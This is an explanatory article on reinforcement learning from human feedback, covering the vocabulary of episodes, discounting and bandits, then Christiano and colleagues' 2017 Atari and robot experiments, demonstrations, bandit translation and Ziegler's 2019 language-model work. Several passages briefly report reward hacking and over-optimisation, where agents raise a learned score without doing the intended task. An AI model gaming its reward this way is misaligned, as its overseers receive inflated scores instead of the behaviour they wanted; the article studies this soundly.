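# From long-horizon control to single-response rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

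## What are an episode, a horizon and a bandit problem?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. From many such choices, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict a numerical score, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method from early control problems to large language models, where the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous.

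RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from tasks with long chains of decisions. A program that plays a video game, for example, acts thousands of times in a row, and one move can affect what happens minutes later. In RLHF, a language model usually gets a prompt, writes a response and receives one score for the whole text. How well the vocabulary fits RLHF depends on what the terms mean.

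### A small game

In a maze with one fork, the player starts at the fork and goes up or down. Each branch leads into a corridor three squares long. On every square, the player chooses between an upper and a lower lane, but both lanes lead to the same place. The upper corridor ends at a treasure worth 1 point, and the lower one ends at a bare wall.

The program that plays is the agent, and the maze is its environment. A state is the situation in which the agent must choose, here the square the player is on. An action is one of the options in that state, here up or down. The agent receives a reward after each action. The reward is a number, which in this maze is 1 for the step that reaches the treasure and 0 for every other step. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A beginner's policy might assign 50% to up and 50% to down on every square. In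 RLHF, the policy is the model being trained.

An episode is one complete run, from the fork to the end of a corridor. The horizon is the number of decisions in an episode over which consequences count. The maze has a horizon of four, with one decision at the fork and three in the corridor. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so it is 1 if the run reaches the treasure and 0 otherwise.

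A value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy. For the beginner, the fork has a value of 0.5, every square of the upper corridor 1, and every square of the lower corridor 0. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Going up at the fork has an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, going down has an advantage of −0.5, and every choice of lane has an advantage of 0. In larger tasks nobody can work these numbers out by hand, so a second network, often called the critic, learns to estimate them.

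*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same terms with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the picture on the screen, or a stack of recent pictures, because a single picture does not show which way things are moving. The action is one choice from a fixed set of controls, and the reward is the change in the game's score.

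### Discounting

The maze ends by itself, but some tasks never do. One of Lambert's examples is a thermostat that earns 1 point at every step when the room is within two degrees of its target. If the thermostat runs for ever, a good policy and a mediocre one both collect an infinite return, and the return no longer tells them apart. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

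$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

$G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, and $r_t$ is the reward at that step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this sum stays finite even in an endless task if the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a thermostat that is always on target and earns a reward of 1 at each step has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

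That figure of 100 also gives a rough idea of how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. A reward 500 steps away keeps only about 0.7% (0.99^500), so the agent has almost no reason to work for it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the agent as neglecting rewards far beyond its "effective horizon". The standard estimate of this horizon is 1/(1 − γ): 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. Small changes in γ therefore matter a great deal when it is near 1. At γ = 0.999, the reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight.

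The discount can also be thought of as a risk that the episode will end early. An agent with γ = 0.99 values future rewards as if each step had a 1% chance of ending the episode.

Discounting is common even in tasks that end. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from a task without discounting and introduce the discount γ only as a setting of the learning algorithm. Ignoring distant rewards makes the learning signal less noisy but also systematically wrong, because the agent no longer learns about the slow consequences of its actions.

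### Markov decision processes and contextual bandits

A task like the maze is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six components: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of the starting states, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

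A bandit problem takes its name from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines and tries to find out which one pays best. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also gets some information before each choice. The maze becomes a contextual bandit if we remove the corridors, give out the treasure at the fork, and put up a sign with a clue about which branch has it in that episode. The player reads the sign, chooses a branch and receives a reward of 0 or 1, and the episode ends.

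| | Markov decision process | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per episode | Usually many | One |
| What the agent sees before it acts | A state, which may depend on its earlier actions | A context, which its actions do not influence |
| What an action affects | The reward and the next state | The reward only |
| Return | The sum of the rewards, possibly with discounting | The single reward |
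| Example | The maze with corridors | The fork with a sign |

In a contextual bandit, unlike in a general MDP, actions never affect the next state. Someone who played the game with the sign a thousand times would have played a thousand separate episodes, because no choice affects the next sign. A contextual bandit is the special case of an MDP with a horizon of one.

A task with a horizon of one can still be hard, because the agent sees the reward only for the action it took and learns nothing directly about the alternatives. It can soon try every action if there are only two, but if there are billions, it will never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

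### Credit assignment

In a long episode, it is hard to tell which of the many actions deserve credit for a good outcome. Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as the task of learning how much an action influences an outcome from limited experience. They illustrate it with a toy task, much like the maze, in which the first action alone determines the result. An agent that sees only the final reward cannot tell this from one run.

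Schulman and colleagues measure exactly how far into the future an action's influence reaches. They take the average reward a given number of steps after the action and subtract the average reward at that same step over all the actions the policy might have taken. For the beginner who goes up at the fork, the difference is 0 immediately, 0 after one or two steps, and 0.5 after three. Credit assignment is hard when large differences appear only after long delays. In a contextual bandit the only possible delay is zero, so credit doesn't have to be divided over time.

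Value functions help because they estimate the final reward before it arrives. In the maze, the value rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as the player goes up, three steps before the treasure, so an agent with an accurate value function can credit that move immediately.

### The policy gradient

Many algorithms, including the ones most common in RLHF, adjust the policy directly. The agent plays some episodes, and an update then makes the actions that went well more likely and the actions that went badly less likely. In symbols:

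$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The parameters θ are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The term with ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. $\Psi_t$ measures how well things went, and can be the return or the advantage, for example. Training makes the action more likely when $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to its size. The calculation does not require the rules of the environment, because they do not depend on θ and so drop out of the derivation.

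When $\Psi_t$ is the return or the true advantage, this update points, on average, towards a higher expected return. But any actual update uses a limited sample of episodes, so it can be very noisy. Suppose that $\Psi_t$ is the return of the whole run. After a run that finds the treasure, the update makes all four of the player's moves more likely, including the three choices of lane that made no difference. The changes to those three choices cancel out over thousands of runs but may not over ten, and there would be many more such changes with 400 irrelevant choices instead of three.

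Schulman and colleagues note that the noise gets worse with a longer horizon, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) looks at the extreme case, a task whose steps are independent of each other, which makes it a series of bandit problems. Treating such a task as one long episode makes learning less efficient, because later rewards contain no information about the current action and counting them only adds noise. The argument is an informal sketch rather than a full proof, but the conclusion is intuitive.

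One standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the value of the current state. Lambert shows that any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged. In the maze, with exact values, the two moves at the fork then get 0.5 and −0.5, and the choices of lane get 0, as they should. A critic's estimates are never exact, but their errors do not change the average update as long as the estimates serve only as a baseline. Many algorithms also use the critic's estimate in place of some of the rewards that actually followed. This reduces the noise further, but errors in the estimate can then bias the update. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise, because more data will average out noise but will not correct a bias. Early work on language models relied on PPO (proximal policy optimization), which usually trains a critic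 and limits the size of each update.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the maze the reward is part of the game. For many real tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a robot that helps people around the house. It is often much easier to look at two attempts and say which is better, and RLHF turns such choices into a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each item has a score, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

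$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The probability never reaches 100%, which leaves room for people to disagree or make mistakes. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If someone chose A and the model scored A one point higher than the alternative, the loss is 0.31. If the model scored A one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Lambert regards the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences. It is only an approximation because people do not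 always choose so consistently.

The formula applies to any two items that a person can compare. In control tasks, the items are usually clips (short segments of an agent's behaviour), and a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps. With language models, the items are usually complete responses, each with a single score.

### Tokens and KL divergence

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step, the model assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a policy whether the action is defined as a single token or as the complete response.

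The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The model in training gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and an older copy of it gives them 50% each. The divergence of the trained model from the copy is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the two models gave the same probabilities. The order of the models matters, since swapping them gives 0.51.

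RLHF on language models commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning began. This matters because the reward model only approximates what people want, so training too hard against it can raise the score while the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

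In the early experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, people compared clips of one or two seconds from episodes that ran for thousands of steps. With language models, one prompt and one response usually make up the entire episode, and people score the whole response. Both versions learn a reward from comparisons and then train a policy on it, but they differ greatly in which decisions people judge and how far ahead those decisions have consequences.

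## How did reward learning work on Atari games and simulated robots?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the true reward. Other researchers had learned rewards from human judgements, but on much simpler tasks. A deep reinforcement learning agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to compare short clips from a tiny sample of the agents' behaviour, and trained a reward model on those comparisons to score the rest.

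### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run side by side, without waiting for each other:

1. The agent acts. The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of these predictions.
2. A person compares. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, and the person answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they tie, or "can't tell".
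3. The reward model learns. Training adjusts it to predict the answers collected so far. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards every "can't tell".

The agent then continues training with the updated reward model, and people compare clips of its new behaviour. In Atari, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random. People made later comparisons at a decreasing rate but continued throughout training, because a reward model trained only on early clips gave wrong rewards for later behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes led to endless rallies.

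The reward model for Atari takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a single number. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black box so that the network could not read it. For the robots, the reward model is a much smaller network that takes the current observation (such as positions and speeds) and the agent's action.

### From one choice to a reward for every step

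People compare whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the two, with the sum of a clip's predicted rewards as its score:

$$R_A = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Here $R_A$ is the total predicted reward for clip A, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ is the predicted reward for observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The sum has no discounting, so a reward counts the same whenever it occurs in the clip.

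Suppose the agent shoots an enemy ship in clip A and nothing much happens in clip B. Each clip has 25 steps. The reward model predicts a reward of 1.01 for the step with the hit and 0.01 for every other step, so the totals are 1.25 for A and 0.25 for B. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability of choosing A to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or 71%. The loss is then 0.35 if the person chooses A and 1.23 if the person chooses B. This correction matters most when the choice looks obvious. If the totals differed by 6 in A's favour, the formula alone would give B a chance of only 0.25%, and choosing B by mistake would produce a loss of 6.0. With the correction, that loss is 2.95, and the loss can never exceed 3.0. Since half of random answers are right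 by chance, the assumption amounts to an error rate of 5%. This was about right or slightly low, since Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found error rates of 5% to 10% among their own labellers in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

The person's choice does not reveal which of the 25 steps made clip A better. The formula uses only each clip's total predicted reward, so choosing A raises the predictions for all its steps equally and lowers those for all of B's steps. The reward model learns to pick out the hit only after many comparisons, because frames with exploding ships appear mostly in preferred clips, while frames of empty sky appear in both preferred and rejected clips. This is a small credit assignment problem, spanning at most 25 steps in Atari, and the reward model solves it by supervised learning from labelled examples.

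The full system trains three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and averages their normalised predictions. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people those on which the models' predictions differ most. This was a rough way to find informative comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### How much of the behaviour people saw

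| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 7 | 8 |
| Clip length | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) | 15 to 60 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Human comparisons per task | 5,500 | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C | TRPO |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | 100 steps (about 7 seconds) | 200 steps (5 to 20 seconds) |

Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 comparisons each used two 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps in all, so people saw at most 0.55% of the agent's behaviour, about five hours. Christiano and colleagues report less than 1% in the paper, but about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference website. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) also report about 0.1% in *Learning through human feedback*. The 0.1% figure is too low for the Atari experiments.

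People took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Human feedback was already cheap enough that reducing it much further would have saved little money.

### What people judged and what the agent had to work out

Most of the labellers were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues asked them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they could see. Before labelling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They were to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, so having more lives left or being on a later level did not make a clip better. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. For Hopper,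 a one-legged robot, they were to judge clips first by movement to the right and use height to break ties.

Labellers therefore did not have to predict the consequences of what they saw. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of blocks, a labeller can prefer the clip in which a block breaks, even if the paddle hit the ball before the clip started. The reinforcement learning algorithm, which received a predicted reward at each of the 50 million steps, had to link the broken block to the earlier movement of the paddle.

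A labeller saw 1.7 seconds of an Atari game in each clip, but with the discount factor in the table, the agent took substantial account of rewards for about seven seconds after each action. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) are both policy gradient algorithms with a critic, and TRPO also limits how much each update can change the policy. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because the reward model changes during training, and these methods had already worked with changing rewards.

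An action with a delayed benefit could therefore earn credit even if no labeller understood why it was good. But the benefit eventually had to be something a labeller would prefer in a short clip, and the agent first had to reach it by trial and error.

### Results on robots and games

To measure how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to an agent trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Human answers typically ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers were clearly better. Labellers had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright,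 but the bonus was less effective. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight robot tasks, so small differences between human and simulated labels are unreliable.

Atari was harder. With simulated labels, the results varied a lot by game:

| Game | Compared with an agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 comparisons |
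| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; scored about 20, or 50 with enough comparisons |
| Enduro | Both agents struggled |

Human labels gave similar or slightly worse results on most games, with two exceptions. In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of this game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. Leike and colleagues describe its performance as superhuman.

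In Enduro, the learned reward was easier to learn from than the game's own reward. The game rewards the player for overtaking other cars, but an agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes one. Nearly all its episodes end with the same poor score, so the policy gradient gets almost no signal. Human labellers tended to prefer clips where the car made progress towards overtaking. The reward model therefore rewarded catching up, and the agent could improve long before it overtook another car. Adding intermediate rewards of this kind is called reward shaping.

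Something similar may happen even when the labeller considers only the true reward. Robots trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes just before a success. The clip formula makes this plausible, since it credits every step in a preferred clip. In the maze from the previous section, clips that end at the treasure would also raise the predicted reward for the corridor leading to it, so the agent would receive some reward soon after it turned the right way. In the published version of the paper, however, they add that the scale of the rewards, or a bonus that kept the policy more random, might explain the difference. Their experiments do not separate these explanations.

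The method was meant for goals that had no ready-made reward. Hopper, a simulated robot, learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip looked less elegant. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing the Atari game Enduro learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. Labelling has become somewhat faster since then. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, using an interface where people compare groups of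 behaviours and so give several preferences at once.

### How long should a clip be?

Christiano and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with single frames instead of clips. The agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons, and would have needed many more to do as well. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, partly because a choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, however long the clips are.

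Labelling time also affected the choice of clip length. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, labelling time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

Later theory gives another reason to avoid long clips. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study an agent that receives a thumbs up or down for each of $m$ equal parts of an episode. The probability of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the total reward in that part. Their upper bound on the reward lost while learning contains the factor

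$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the episode and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. For 100 steps with rewards of up to 0.2, the factor is about 22,000 with one judgement per episode, 148 with two and 2.7 with ten. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid nearly this exponential growth in the worst case. The cause is the flat ends of the logistic curve. When totals are large, the answer is almost always yes or almost always no, and it barely changes if one action was slightly better. If the agent instead receives the total reward of each part as a number, dividing the episode into more parts hardly helps.

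Clips can also be too short. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train a policy directly from comparisons of clips, with neither a reward model nor a critic. They assume that the evaluator judges what happens in a clip and also makes a rough guess about how well things will go afterwards. For clips of $L$ steps and a budget of $N$ steps that the evaluator can watch, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

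$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term grows with clip length because the same budget covers fewer clips. The second comes from the evaluator's guess, which can be wrong by up to $\nu$ and matters less when it concerns a more distant future. With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 to 40 steps multiplies the first term by 2.8 and cuts the second by about 30%. In tests with simulated preferences on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the best clip length rose with the budget, as predicted. The 2017 labellers did not need to guess this way, because the reinforcement learning algorithm accounted for later rewards. For them, the main drawback of very short clips was the lack of context.

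### Comparisons or scores?

In another test, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip and trained it to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. In Atari, where they limited rewards to between −1 and 1, neither approach was consistently better. The test did not examine their main reason for using comparisons, which was that people find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

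The advantage of comparisons on robot tasks may not be general, either. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and ratings from 1 to 10, in ten environments. Other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. But this feedback was simulated too, with the same kind of artificial noise throughout, so the study does not show which kind real people give most reliably.

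### Why every episode had the same length

In many standard tasks, an episode ends when the agent fails, such as when a robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart until the pole falls. The agent will learn to do this even from a reward model that has learned nothing and always outputs 1, because longer episodes collect more reward. In MountainCar, the episode ends instead when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent given a constant reward of −1 will learn to get there quickly. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from rewards and demonstrations, an algorithm can solve either task by learning "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

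Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the sign of the reward, because adding 1 to the reward at every step leaves the difference between the clips' totals unchanged. Adding a constant doesn't affect the policy when episodes have a fixed length. But when episodes can end early, the constant can determine whether the agent tries to survive or to finish as soon as possible.

Christiano and colleagues therefore removed the early endings. On the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty that the agent had to learn from comparisons. In Atari, they hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, so play became one continuous episode. By default, the imitation library now blocks this type of algorithm from training on tasks with variable-length episodes.

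### Adding demonstrations

People can only choose between things the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs long sequences of correct moves to score any points, so an untrained agent produces clips in which nothing useful happens. Most comparisons between these clips are ties, so the reward model learns very little. A year after the first experiments, Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve this by giving the agent a better starting point.

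An expert game tester first played between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate these demonstrations, and people or a simulated labeller then compared clips of its play, much as before. The reward model was similar to the earlier one but had no ensemble, since using one to choose clips had worked no better than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues trained the policy with a version of DQN (deep Q-network) that also learns from demonstrations. DQN learns the value of each action and usually picks the best one. They tested the method on nine games with between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons, mostly from the simulated labeller.

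Even without demonstrations, the new algorithm changed the results considerably:

| Game | A3C, 5,500 comparisons (2017) | DQN, 6,800 comparisons (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

A2C belongs to the A3C family of algorithms. The two sets of experiments also differ in other details, but the figures suggest that the results depended a lot on how well an algorithm could explore and assign credit. Seaquest showed a different weakness. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and the DQN agents never learned to surface. With the episode endings removed, running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying underwater left more time to shoot enemies.

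On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress. On Hero, another game that is hard to explore, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. On Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement. But on Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the trained agents.

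Human labellers can guide exploration by rewarding promising moves, as they did in Enduro in 2017, but in the 2018 experiments this often backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge, labellers penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Ibarz and colleagues also found reward hacking when they trained new agents on a reward model that no longer received new labels.

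Comparisons and demonstrations worked best together. Adding about 1,000 comparisons to the demonstrations was enough for the agent to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the imitating agent much worse unless the system also generated labels that preferred the expert's clips to the agent's. With such labels, the agent scored about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while the expert averaged about 33,000. An agent with the same demonstrations and the true reward reached only 4,640, so a perfect reward model would have closed little of the gap to the expert.

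## What changed when the method moved to language models?

Early research on reinforcement learning for text mostly used rewards that a computer could calculate. In machine translation, the reward was usually BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with one by a human translator. BLEU requires a human translation of every training sentence, which is expensive. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than write one, so between 2016 and 2018 several groups tried to train translation systems on ratings alone. In doing so, they came to treat a whole text as one action.

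### Translation as a bandit problem

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, described a system that produces a single translation of a sentence and receives a score for it, but never sees a correct translation. This is a contextual bandit, with the source sentence as the context and the complete translation as the action. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2016) describes the method as an MDP with a single state and a context. It also tested learning from simulated preferences between two outputs, which was the fastest of the methods compared because the updates were less noisy.

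A translation system has vastly more actions to choose from than a slot machine player, who has only a handful. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 different sentences of 20 words. The system tries one of them and gets one score. It can still learn because translations share words and phrases, so a good score for one also makes similar ones more likely.

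Starting from a system that can already translate also helps, whereas the Atari agents started by pressing buttons at random. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, first trained a French-to-English network in the ordinary way, on proceedings of the European Parliament. They then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks using only ratings simulated from BLEU scores. Quality rose by 4.08 BLEU points on the news texts and 5.89 on the talks.

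Nguyen and colleagues also called their task a bandit problem, but they trained the system as if each word were a separate action. The state was the network's internal representation of the source sentence and the words so far, and the reward arrived after the last word. Their first attempt used a critic that estimated the value of every possible next word. It failed, partly because there were no intermediate rewards to learn from. They then switched to A2C, the algorithm from the Atari experiments, with a critic that estimated only the value of the translation so far. After one pass through about 167,000 German sentences, the average score of the system's translations rose by 2.82 BLEU points, and by 1.82 on unseen test sentences. When they added as much noise to the scores as they had measured in human ratings, the average gain during training shrank by about 30%.

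Real ratings were harder to use than simulated ones. In an online shop, 148,000 star ratings for about 70,000 translated product titles had failed to improve a translation system. Simulated ratings had worked on the same kind of text, so Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the real ones were unreliable. They asked 16 students to rate 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others to compare the same translations in pairs. Agreement among raters was 0.23 for scores and 0.24 for comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adjusting the scores for harsh and generous raters raised their agreement to 0.28.

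Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a network to predict the adjusted scores and used its predictions as the reward. This improved the translation system by more than 1 BLEU point, using only 800 rated translations. They noted that, unlike Christiano and colleagues, they took all their ratings from a fixed log and collected no new ones during training. Their system thus already had a pretrained policy, a learned reward for each whole text, and labels collected in advance. Later work on language models combined the same three elements on a much larger scale.

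### Two million short episodes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 reward learning method to a large pretrained language model. The team worked at OpenAI and included Christiano. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which had learned to predict the next token in text from web pages.

In the simplest tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it for 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the most positive one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. Showing four at a time saved effort, because the labeller had to read the excerpt only once. The reward model $r$ gave each continuation a score, and the predicted probability that a person would pick continuation $b$ was

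$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}.$$

The reward model's scores for the four continuations determine the predicted chance that a person will choose each one. If all four scores are equal, each continuation has a 25% chance. If one scores a point higher than the other three, its chance is 48%. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produced a single number, so it did not have to learn English from a few thousand choices.

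The policy also started as a copy of the language model. PPO trained it for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one excerpt and one continuation, with a discount factor of 1. The reward included a KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the excerpt, $y$ the continuation, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the original model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy gives a continuation 20 times its original probability, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Besides limiting over-optimisation, the penalty kept the policy's output varied. In the style tasks, where labellers judged only the style, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. The Atari experiments had no such penalty. Their policies started by pressing buttons at random, and staying close to that behaviour would not have been useful.

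The style tasks needed few labels. Labellers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original 88% of the time for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Training on 20,000 choices gave about the same results. Labellers also preferred the positive model 77% of the time to one trained on scores from an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews, so the human choices contained information that the classifier's scores did not.

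Short episodes also let Ziegler and colleagues check how close PPO came to the best policy. For a known reward and a given $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each continuation by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Using a smaller model and the review classifier as the reward, they estimated this policy's performance by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After 2 million episodes, PPO was well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

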